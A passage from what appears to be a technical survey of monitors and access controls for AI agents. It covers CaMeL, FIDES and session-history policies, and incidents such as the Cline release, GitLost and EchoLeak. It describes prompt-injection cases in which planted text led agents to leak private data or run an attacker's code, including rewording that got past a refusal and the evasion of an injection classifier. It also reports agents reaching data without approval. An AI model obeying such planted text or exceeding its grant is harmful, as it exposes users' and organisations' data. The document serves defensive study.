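Ordinary programs can use all six unchecked paths but sandboxed agents can't, so Son's narrower claim of complete mediation for those agents is defensible. An operator who also runs ordinary programs would still be exposed to the six unchecked paths. The correction is a good reason to ask any gateway's designer for a list of routes, since tests that send every attack through the gateway can't reveal a route around it.

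The service that receives a call can check every request for its own resources, wherever the request comes from. A bank, for example, can check a payment from the finance sub-agent, a forgotten script or a session opened an hour ago. But it can't tell that the user asked only for a summary unless the credential records that limit. If the bank accepts any valid credential by default, the payment goes through when someone has forgotten to write the rule that would block it.

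An operating system can make up for a missing wrapper. Khan confined tools so that their only permitted network connection was to SoundGate. A tool without a wrapper then failed with an error when it tried to reach anything else, so its developer would find the mistake the first time the tool ran. The network restriction doesn't cover files, shared memory or messages between programs on the same machine. In a separate test, an unwrapped tool could get data out through all three until Khan added rules that denied such operations by default, which blocked all of them.

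The operating system still can't distinguish the cleaner's account from the outsider's if both payments go to the same bank. It works best for forcing calls through a gateway that does check the payee. The gateway can then hold the policy in one place, and if a developer forgets a wrapper, the call fails instead of going through unchecked.

A check can also fail after installation. When Khan shut SoundGate down during a session, the wrapper refused the next action. Son's gateway denies all tool calls if the model it uses for part of its check is unavailable. Metis lets the user choose a mode that skips most approvals. In that mode, an error in the optional model check allows the call, although some fixed checks still apply. Yu documents this as a consequence of the user's choice. An operator who relied on the model check in that mode would see no refusal to show that it had stopped working.

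### When a repeat check is unnecessary

Complete mediation doesn't require every agent to judge the same request again. If the assistant sorts the invoices by date and passes the list to the finance sub-agent, neither step moves money. A monitor can leave both alone, provided that it checks the payment when the sub-agent makes it. An earlier decision can safely stand in for a new check when three conditions hold:

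- The later step exercises no authority that the earlier check didn't cover.
- The arguments and the grant are the same as when the monitor checked them.
- Nobody can revoke the grant between the check and the action.

A repeated payment fails the first condition even though nothing about the call has changed. If the monitor approved £1,500 for the cleaner and the software sends the payment again, the company spends another £1,500. Khan found that when a LangGraph step performs an action and then pauses for approval, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning after the user approves, so the action happens twice. SoundGate refuses to release the same action again, provided both attempts carry the same idempotency key.

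The second condition concerns the resource itself, not just its name. Son notes that another process may change where a file path leads after the gateway checks it but before a tool opens it. The gateway's decision was correct for the old file. To prevent this, the monitor could open the file itself and pass the tool a capability for it, as Hardy proposed for the compiler's output.

When the third condition fails, the usual reason is cancellation, as with the payment worker whose queued job starts after the user has cancelled the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't let AgentCap's gateway rely on a stored result. Metis handles a similar case by applying its planning-mode restrictions before it looks at permissions the user granted earlier, so an old "allow" can't authorise a change once the user has switched to planning.

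A monitor can meet the third condition by checking and acting in one uninterrupted step. An operator might also accept a short delay before cancellation takes effect, for example by letting an agent reuse, for a few seconds, its permission to read the supplier register. The risk is reasonable for reading a register but not for making payments.

Commands in an open shell nearly always fail the second condition, because each command has new arguments. Either the monitor must check each command, or the operator must confine the shell so that every command it could run is acceptable. Codex's sandbox confined the shell this way for files outside the project folder, so the gap in the command check didn't matter there.

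### Delay and wrongful refusal

Developers sometimes skip repeat checks to save time, but the measurements below suggest that this saves little when the check consists of fixed rules. The measurements come from different machines and cover different work, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Check | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi's token broker | 2.6 microseconds |
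| Governed MCP, without its model check | 11.3 microseconds |
| *Bounded Agents* | 0.24 milliseconds for all but the slowest 1% of checks, on an idle machine |
| SoundGate | About 1 millisecond for each action that changes something |
| Governed MCP's model check | 332 to 556 milliseconds, depending on the model |

The last row also gives a rough idea of how long a model call takes. Governed MCP's model reads a short prompt about the tool call, and the gateway compares how strongly the model favours "safe" and "dangerous" as its next word. This takes 358 milliseconds on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. An agent's own call normally takes longer on similar hardware, because the agent reads more text and writes a whole response. Even this short call takes about 350 times as long as a SoundGate check and more than 30,000 times as long as Governed MCP's fixed rules. An agent that made 100 changes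 would spend about a tenth of a second waiting for SoundGate.

Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem than the delay from checking calls. The monitor in *Bounded Agents* takes a quarter of a millisecond per check, but across 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo, agents using it completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks in one setting and 13.9 fewer in another, or roughly 82 and 132 tasks. If a person needed one minute to rescue a failed task, that would equal the delay from about 250,000 checks.

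Wrongful refusals come from what the policy forbids, not from how often the monitor applies it. Repeating a check against a fixed rule adds none if the call and the grant are unchanged, because the rule gives the same answer. Repeated requests can lead to a refusal, however, if the monitor keeps a running score or limits the rate of calls. If the user has cancelled the task since the first check, the second will correctly give a different answer. Each additional check that must be running before an agent can act can also stop legitimate work if it has an outage.

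A second model is much more expensive to consult repeatedly, and it makes mistakes. On Son's test of 101 tool requests, the gateway's F1 score was 0.789 with the model check and 0.357 without it. The model caught things that Son's fixed rules missed, but the gateway still made many errors. It makes sense to reserve the model check for calls whose danger depends on their meaning, and to have fixed rules check payees, amounts and revocation every time.

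Human approval takes the longest. Khan allows seconds to minutes for each decision, and Gemini's Default mode requires approval for 473 of the 552 outcomes it can reach. A developer who wants a faster agent would save far more time by narrowing the grant so that fewer actions need approval than by removing a one-millisecond check.

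## Harm done through permitted actions

An outsider's email can still do harm even if a monitor checks every route to the bank and every grant lists the right suppliers. Text planted in the email could lead the payment worker to pay the cleaner the full £1,500 that its grant allows when this month's bill is only £900. It could lead the assistant to open the payroll file and then email a supplier, when the user has permitted both actions. It could also lead the finance sub-agent to put a confidential figure in the reference field of a genuine payment.

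None of these calls exceeds a permission, so a monitor that checks only the tool, the payee and the amount allows them all. To stop them, it would also have to check where the values came from, what the agent did earlier, or what the message contains.

### Labels that follow the data

AgentCap's check on an argument's source works for an account number copied exactly, but not for a summary that a model wrote from several documents. Information-flow control labels data and passes the labels on to everything derived from it.

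Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label can list who may read it. When an agent combines two items, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read a contract, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read a price list, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

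Models make this harder, because anything in the context can affect the output. Once the assistant has read a stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including its next tool call. A strict monitor would then refuse every payment for the rest of the task.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the first two to the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text.

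### CaMeL: planning before reading

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It would handle the invoice task as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short Python program that fetches the emails, finds the supplier and amount on each invoice, looks up the supplier's account in the register and makes the payment.
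2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the emails in variables, whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The quarantined model extracts the supplier's name and the amount from each email.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and passes the tags on to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against the operator's policies.

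*CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up that adds temporal logic to CaMeL, explains that the plan protects the choice of actions and the tags protect the data. The CaMeL paper calls the tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data rather than grant access to it.

The plan has control-flow integrity, which means the agent can make only the tool calls its program already contains. Planted text may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. An outsider's request for an extra transfer therefore doesn't change the plan.

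An attacker might still get the quarantined model to report a false amount. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the quarantined model from the planning model doesn't by itself protect the data in a planned call, so CaMeL also needs its policies. A policy could accept account numbers only from the supplier register, or block an email that would send a confidential document to someone who may not read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this idea in a small programming language that can express CaMeL's design. It proves that changes to untrusted data can't affect any value that the program checks and finds to be trusted.

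The cleaner's inflated bill remains a problem because the amount appears only on the invoice. If the policy accepts amounts from emails, the overpayment goes through. If it doesn't, the company needs another source for the amount, such as a purchase order.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In the paper's example, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

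The database agent and the orchestrator both follow their programs. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its request to a notification agent, whose planning model treats the whole request as the user's instruction. That model then writes a program with an extra step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this weakness boundary laundering. They prove that if one agent can include a tool's untrusted output in a request to another, that output can shape the second agent's plan for at least one user request.

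The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request between agents into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the summary must be passed as a variable, along with its tags.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several sub-agents and running 949 attacked cases with each of five models. The table shows the attack success rates.

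| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks designed to defeat the model might succeed. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the findings of zero successful attacks don't cover false amounts or other manipulated values in planned calls.

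The utility test used 112 tasks from a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, that require several agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points, a difference small enough to be chance. The losses were 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 0.85 points for Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models.

Part of the drawback is that the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

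Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools whose operations have a clear meaning, such as "send email". A browser agent may have only clicks and keystrokes, and a policy about clicks can't distinguish a payment from a search. For such agents, they suggest checking the web requests that the clicks produce.

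### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. After each tool call, FIDES compares the labels on the result with the label on the planner's context. If part of the result has a stricter label, FIDES replaces that part with a variable name and leaves the rest visible. For example, the planner might see an email's trusted fields, but only a variable name in place of the body.

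Sometimes the planner can't continue without information from the hidden text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner can send that question to a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. An operator can therefore let the planner act on the answer while still keeping the email's free text hidden from the planner.

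FIDES then applies two main policies:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. The operator decides which arguments must also be trusted, so a message might include untrusted text as long as its recipient is trusted.
- Data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read that destination may read the data.

The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, rules out direct flows of private data to a public place. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails the courier only when the payroll file shows a shortfall, the courier can learn about the shortfall from an email that doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

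Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and reviewed the successful attacks by hand. They counted 152 successes against an ordinary planner, 21 against FIDES without its policies and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against the full system. One reason they gave for discounting a success was that the policy allowed the action, but a permitted action can still harm the user. They also labelled a field as untrusted whenever an AgentDojo attack used it, whereas an operator has to choose labels without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

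The share of legitimate tasks completed without an attack, again with GPT-4o, was as follows:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

If an operator already enforces these policies, hiding untrusted text makes the agent more useful in every area except travel. Compared with the unprotected agent, however, FIDES lost nearly half of the banking and Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent.

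Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a reasoning model also released in 2024, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Current models would probably lose even less, as the two strongest models did with CaMeL, but they can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking about untrusted values

A user may want the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an installation guide. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lets the user decide whether it does. In the paper's design, a trusted agent holds the user's full access, and an untrusted agent with a weaker access token reads outside content. The trusted agent sees untrusted values only as identifiers, such as "#DATA0".

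Software tracks these identifiers and alerts the user when an untrusted value is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer, or when the trusted agent asks to treat untrusted text as instructions. The alert shows the value, its source and its destination. If the trust settings are correct, an untrusted value can reach a privileged call only if the software alerts the user or the user has given standing approval.

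Kim and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo and on a set of operating-system tasks. Without protection, attacks succeeded in 39–81% of the AgentDojo tasks and 95–100% of the operating-system tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the success rate was zero for every model on both. But they counted an attack as a failure as soon as an alert appeared, since the user might refuse. The zero rates therefore show that users always had a chance to stop the attack, but not whether they would have done so.

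The system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for one that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as false only if it doesn't involve both untrusted data and a privileged use. In the invoice task, every honest bill would trigger an alert because its amount comes from an email. A user who remembered that the cleaner was owed £900 could catch the overpayment, but might not look after approving dozens of such alerts.

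On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that agents completed without a successful attack rose from 27.84% to 55.67% across the four models. Each task took about 63% longer and used 91% more text tokens. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the unprotected agent had completed. They attributed three-quarters of the protected agent's failures to models mishandling the untrusted data, usually by using an identifier incorrectly.

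### Permitted steps that combine into a leak

Tracking data through a whole task requires an agent built for that purpose, but *Bounded Agents* proposes a coarser method that works with an ordinary agent. For each session, the infrastructure keeps a record called the Agentic Principal Chain, which contains the chain of delegations, the limits at each step, the task declared at the start and the types of action taken so far.

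The operator assigns every tool to an action type, such as "read" or "send externally", and lists the pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. If H is the set of types already used and X is the list of forbidden pairs, the monitor applies this rule:

refuse action a if X contains the pair {type(a), t} for some t in H

Suppose a policy forbids combining two actions in one session: reading confidential data and sending an external message. Either action is acceptable alone, but after an assistant opens a payroll file, the monitor blocks its email to a supplier. Giving the two steps to different sub-agents doesn't help an attacker, because the monitor checks the history of the whole session.

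*Bounded Agents* proves that this rule is sound if every forbidden outcome requires at least two types of action and X contains, for each outcome, a pair of action types that the outcome requires. To produce a forbidden outcome, an agent would have to perform both actions in its pair, but the monitor records whichever comes first and refuses the other.

The monitor must check and record requests one at a time, as with a shared budget. The operator can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing it to a file and then sending it internally, even if no pair of those actions is forbidden.

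The monitor doesn't track whether the email contains anything from the payroll file, so this rule blocks even an unrelated email, which FIDES could allow. If a task needs both actions, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer, the task declared at the start can include an exception for that pair. The rule then gives no protection against that pair in that session.

The evaluation had 3,154 cases in six parts.

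| Part | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation chains of two to eight steps | 99 | The monitor decided every case as expected |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | It blocked all 544 data thefts but allowed 60.4% of the 510 attacks aimed at direct harm |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 | It blocked all 200 disruptive attacks and 140 of the 200 stealthy ones |
| AgentDojo, with the attacker's call inserted | 609 | 18 attacks succeeded |
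| AgentDojo, utility | 949 | The agent completed 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks |
| Variants of attacks designed for this monitor | 43 | It blocked 23 of the 24 that sought a forbidden outcome |

The total includes 949 utility cases, which measure completed tasks, and the two AgentDojo parts overlap, so it is not a count of attacks. In the InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench parts, a program supplied the attacker's calls and the monitor only had to judge them.

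Stealing data usually takes two calls, a read and a send, so a complete list of forbidden pairs stops it. When the researcher removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of InjecAgent's data thefts succeeded. A payment to the wrong person takes only one call, so a list of pairs can't stop it.

Of the 18 attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. The other four deleted a file after reading, a pair of actions that the list didn't forbid. The variant that got past the monitor read the data in one session and sent it in another.

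The two utility figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Utility fell less when a simulated person approved the actions that needed human approval than when the system refused them. Even with approvals, the completion rate for office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7%, while the rate for travel tasks barely changed.

*Bounded Agents* also compared its monitor with Progent, using handwritten policies. Both stopped every attack in the areas tested, and their utility was similar in banking and office work. AgentDojo therefore provides little evidence of what checking the history adds to good limits on individual calls. InjecAgent's data-theft attacks provide better evidence, because removing a single pair let many of them succeed.

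### A leak through the channel the task needs

Forbidding a combination of actions doesn't work when the task requires that combination. One of DelegateGuard's test workflows asks an agent to review code containing a vulnerability that is still under embargo and to post its comments in a public repository. The agent has to read confidential material and then write publicly, so an attacker succeeds if a comment reveals too much.

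Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a large class of monitors can't prevent an agent from leaking secrets through permitted actions. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor that bases its decision on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and delegation chain, and ignores the content and length of the message. If a grant permits a sink that outsiders can observe, an agent can send secret content through that sink with the monitor's approval.

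The proof compares two messages:

1. The task needs the sink, so for some values of these inputs the monitor permits a harmless message m₀. In symbols, D(h, p, L, o, s, c) = allow.
2. Replace m₀ with a message m₁ that contains the secret, and keep all six inputs the same.
3. The message isn't an input to D, so the decision is still "allow".
4. Anyone who can observe the sink can now read the secret.

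The second step requires the labels to stay the same when the message changes, which is possible in DelegateGuard's prototype because the acting agent declares them. A system that attaches labels itself, as FIDES does, could detect a payroll figure in the comment, but not an extra sentence about the vulnerability if the legitimate comment came from the same confidential report and so had the same labels.

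Tran-Truong and colleagues then wrote 26 attacks with the defence in mind. Some, included as a control, requested authority that the grant lacked. The others stayed within the grant by declaring a misleading purpose, leaving out labels, passing data through shared memory or using a public sink that the task needed. The researchers tested each attack under five treatments, including no defence, and also tested five legitimate actions.

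| Defence | What it checks | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Allowlist | Whether the sink is on the workflow's list | 3 | 0 |
| Label monitor | Whether the sink may receive data with the declared labels | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | Whether the message contains the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | The grant and its delegation chain | 3 | 0 |

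DelegateGuard's three leaks were all in the code-review workflow, and the plain allowlist leaked the same three, so on this measure capabilities were no better than a list of permitted sinks. They did better in the separate tests with cancelled tasks and the wrong kind of data. The label monitor is a simplified stand-in for systems such as FIDES, so its result doesn't measure how FIDES would perform.

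Further tests confirmed that the public sink was the cause. In three more workflows with observable sinks, DelegateGuard let 36 of 84 attacks through. When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every legitimate sink as private, all the leaks disappeared.

They also ran 90 longer workflows in which Qwen2.5-7B agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Half of the runs included an attack. Data leaked in 38 of those 45 runs without protection and in nine with DelegateGuard. The agents completed all 45 harmless runs.

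The 45 attacked runs were divided equally among five workflows. All nine code review runs leaked, and no others did. The fall from 84% to 20% therefore combines complete protection in four workflows with no protection in code review. An operator whose agents mostly write to public places should expect results closer to those for code review.

### Checking content and approving its release

The output monitor stopped every leak because it looked for a known marker that the researchers had placed in the secret. But most of the legitimate actions also sent confidential material, such as a contract summary to the user who had asked for it, and the monitor could not tell whether a recipient was entitled to the content. In a separate test of complete workflows, the monitor prevented all leaks but let agents finish only 20% of the legitimate tasks.

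Its task was also easier than a real content check's would be. An attacker can have the agent reword, translate or encode a secret so that no known phrase appears. A language model might recognise some of these versions, but it would make mistakes and have to read text the attacker had influenced.

Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with content checks on sinks that outsiders can observe. The contract summary could then go to the user without a content check, while the public code review would get one. This should avoid most of the wrongful refusals, because only one of the five workflows has a public sink. They leave building and testing the combination to future work.

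They also recommend what security researchers call declassification, in which a trusted person or component explicitly approves sending particular information to a particular destination. For the code review, a maintainer could read each comment before the agent posts it. This can catch a disclosure that fixed rules would miss, but it delays each comment, and the maintainer could still overlook a secret hidden in ordinary wording.

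A decision to release data offers little protection if an attacker has influenced it. Under FIDES's policy on consequential actions, an agent can't send private data in response to something in an untrusted email. If the call comes from a trusted context, Costa and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume the release is intentional. The code-review agent can't easily keep its context trusted, because the code it has to read may contain planted comments.

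Another approach is to limit how much information a channel can carry. A choice from k fixed options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. However, 27 such answers are enough to convey any eight-digit number. FIDES supports these restricted answers, but Costa and colleagues left them out of their AgentDojo tests, so those tests don't measure how much the restriction reduces utility.

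The host can restrict the payment reference in the invoice task in the same way. If the finance sub-agent can write the reference freely, it can include a confidential figure. If the host instead fills in an invoice number from the company's own records, the sub-agent can't include the figure there, but it also can't add a note for the supplier.

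## What excess authority has cost in deployed systems

Most well-documented cases in which someone used planted text to exploit an agent's broad access are demonstrations by security researchers, such as Costello's tests on ServiceNow. But in February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of a real product after its makers had given an agent too much access.

### The unauthorised Cline release

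On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added an agent running Claude to sort incoming problem reports, or issues, on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the issue-sorting agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

The agent's permissions on GitHub looked modest. It could read the code but not change it, and it could write only to issues. But its job shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who could run commands in the agent's job could tamper with files used by the publishing job, which held the publishing credentials. The agent's authority therefore included publishing Cline, even though it had no permission to do so.

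The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the credentials for Cline's nightly version could also publish the main product. Two marketplaces for editor extensions tie their tokens to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for both versions.

Cline didn't act on the report until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer.

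The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads, although one machine can download a package several times. Rizwan reports that nobody took user data and describes OpenClaw as legitimate software that poses no security risk. The report quoted by LWN describes OpenClaw as an agent with full system access, so users who had chosen one agent got a second without knowing it.

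The unauthorised release certainly happened, and it was probably linked to planted text. Adnan Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the start of February. He considers the issue agent the most obvious way in but doesn't claim to have proved it. In his own tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction every time.

Narrower permissions could have stopped this attack at several points. Adnan Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and editing tools and leaving only file reads and the GitHub commands it needed. Planted text could still have produced a misleading comment, but the agent could not have run the attacker's code. He also recommended releasing nightly versions through a separate publisher with credentials that could not publish the main product.

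Shorter-lived credentials would have helped too. On 10 February, a week before the release, someone wrote to him claiming to have working Cline credentials. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It also removed the issue agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

### Private code in a public comment

In July 2026 Noma Security demonstrated an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that it called GitLost. The service lets an agent follow written instructions to look after a code repository. Noma used its own repositories, so no other organisation lost data, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

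Noma's agent read each issue that someone assigned and replied in a public comment. It could also read a private repository in the same organisation. The researchers planted a request in a public issue, written as a routine message from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from the private repository into its reply. The model had refused the planted instruction when it appeared alone, but a small change in wording got past the refusal.

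According to GitHub's documentation, the agent starts with read-only access, and a separate job cleans and posts its output. This separation limits what the agent can change, but the workflow had to post comments, so the private text left through a permitted channel.

The agent had more read access than it needed. By default, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, it can read only its own repository and public ones. An operator has to add a token to let it read other private repositories, and the agent can then read everything that token covers unless the operator also sets a list of allowed repositories. Restricting the list to the current repository would have prevented this leak, because that repository was already public.

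If a task needs one private repository, the operator can limit the agent's private access to that repository. An attacker could still try to extract its contents, so the operator would also need to control what the agent posts. GitHub documents a filter that hides outsiders' text from agents in public repositories, but operators have to turn it off for an agent whose job is to read outsiders' issues.

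Noma proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added one when The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*, and there was no code fix. Noma also advises restricting an agent's permissions and what it can disclose publicly, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had demonstrated a similar attack in 2025 on agents connected to GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server. Willison describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how a planted issue in a public repository led an agent to disclose private information about its user. The agent could read the same repositories as its user. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones.

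### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that finds information in an organisation's emails and documents. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could extract private data from it by sending an employee one email, even if the employee did nothing unusual. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack, called EchoLeak, could expose any data in Copilot's context and that Microsoft completed its fix in May.

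EchoLeak was a flaw in a product that companies were using, but it caused no known loss. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* found no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Customers did not have to do anything to fix the flaw.

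Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, describes how the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions and its filter for removing links. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, explains that the data got out as part of a web address that Copilot had written.

Copilot's grant is harder to narrow than that of Cline's issue agent, which didn't need a shell to sort reports. An assistant that answers questions about a person's work needs access to both emails and private files, but it rarely needs all of them for one question. If an employee asks about the payroll file, the host could retrieve that file and leave out emails from strangers. The host could also prevent Copilot's output from contacting outside addresses after Copilot has read private data. The first limit would keep planted text away from many private files, and the second would block this route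 for leaking data when a question requires both strangers' emails and private files.

### Estimating what a narrower grant saves

An operator can estimate the benefit of narrowing a grant with a simple formula:

expected loss = p × V

Let p be the chance that one attempted injection succeeds, and V the value of what the agent can reach. Suppose an agent answers public issues and can read 40 private repositories. Leaking each one would cost the company £50,000, so V is £2 million. Suppose each malicious issue has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attacker takes everything the agent can read. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the cases.

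The last column assumes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The loss counts only once because the code is already exposed after the first leak.

| What the agent can read | Value reachable | Expected loss from one attempt | Expected loss from 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 private repositories | £2,000,000 | £20,000 | About £1,268,000 |
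| The one private repository its task needs | £50,000 | £500 | About £31,700 |
| Only public repositories | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Limiting the agent to one private repository reduces the expected loss by 97.5%, however many times the attacker tries. Using a more resistant model helps less as the number of attempts grows. If the company kept the wide grant but halved p to 0.5%, the expected loss from one attempt would fall by half, to £10,000. Over 100 attempts it would fall by only 38%, to about £788,000.

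Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and make later attempts more likely to succeed. Failures can also be correlated between organisations that use the same model and workflow. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a leak. The average is ten leaks whether or not the failures are correlated. If they are independent, the number will nearly always be below 25. If the same attack wording works either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 99% chance of no leaks and a 1% chance of 1,000. A single company may not notice the difference, but an insurer or the supplier of the workflow would.

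V is also difficult to estimate. An estimate based on the permissions of Cline's issue agent would have included some comments and a public codebase but omitted the ability to publish software to millions of users. The loss was much smaller than the value within reach, partly because whoever published the altered version added no malicious code.

The formula also omits the cost of narrowing. If the agent sometimes needs the other 39 repositories to answer a question, employees will have to do that work or approve extra access. With one expected attempt, narrowing saves £19,500, so it is worthwhile only if this extra work costs less than that.

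### How common broad access is

1Password, which sells password and credential management, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data that no one had approved them to access. Forty percent of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

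Forty-seven percent of the developers said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions in a web page, document, email or tool output. Some of these actions may have been trivial, so the figure doesn't show how many developers suffered an attack or a loss. A third of developers who used agents reported a breach or security incident at their company involving a non-human account with too many privileges. Scripts and ordinary services also use such accounts, so agents may not have caused all of these incidents.

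Some of the harm involved no attacker. One respondent described an agent that pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, which led to errors in reports that took a while to trace.

Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have or taken an unapproved action. 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

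Both companies benefit if customers worry about excessive access, and their surveys rely on what respondents chose to report. The true rates could be higher, because respondents who can't audit every action may miss incidents. They could also be lower if respondents counted ordinary software errors as security problems.

Independent researchers have done narrower studies. Zhou and colleagues scanned Model Context Protocol servers, and SkillScope examined packaged skills. Both found excessive access by inspecting real software rather than asking its owners. *GitInject* (2026) examines GitHub workflow agents, which read text from outsiders while holding repository tokens and can often run commands. These studies support the surveys' claim that broad access is common, but they don't measure how often it leads to a loss.

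### What current guidance recommends

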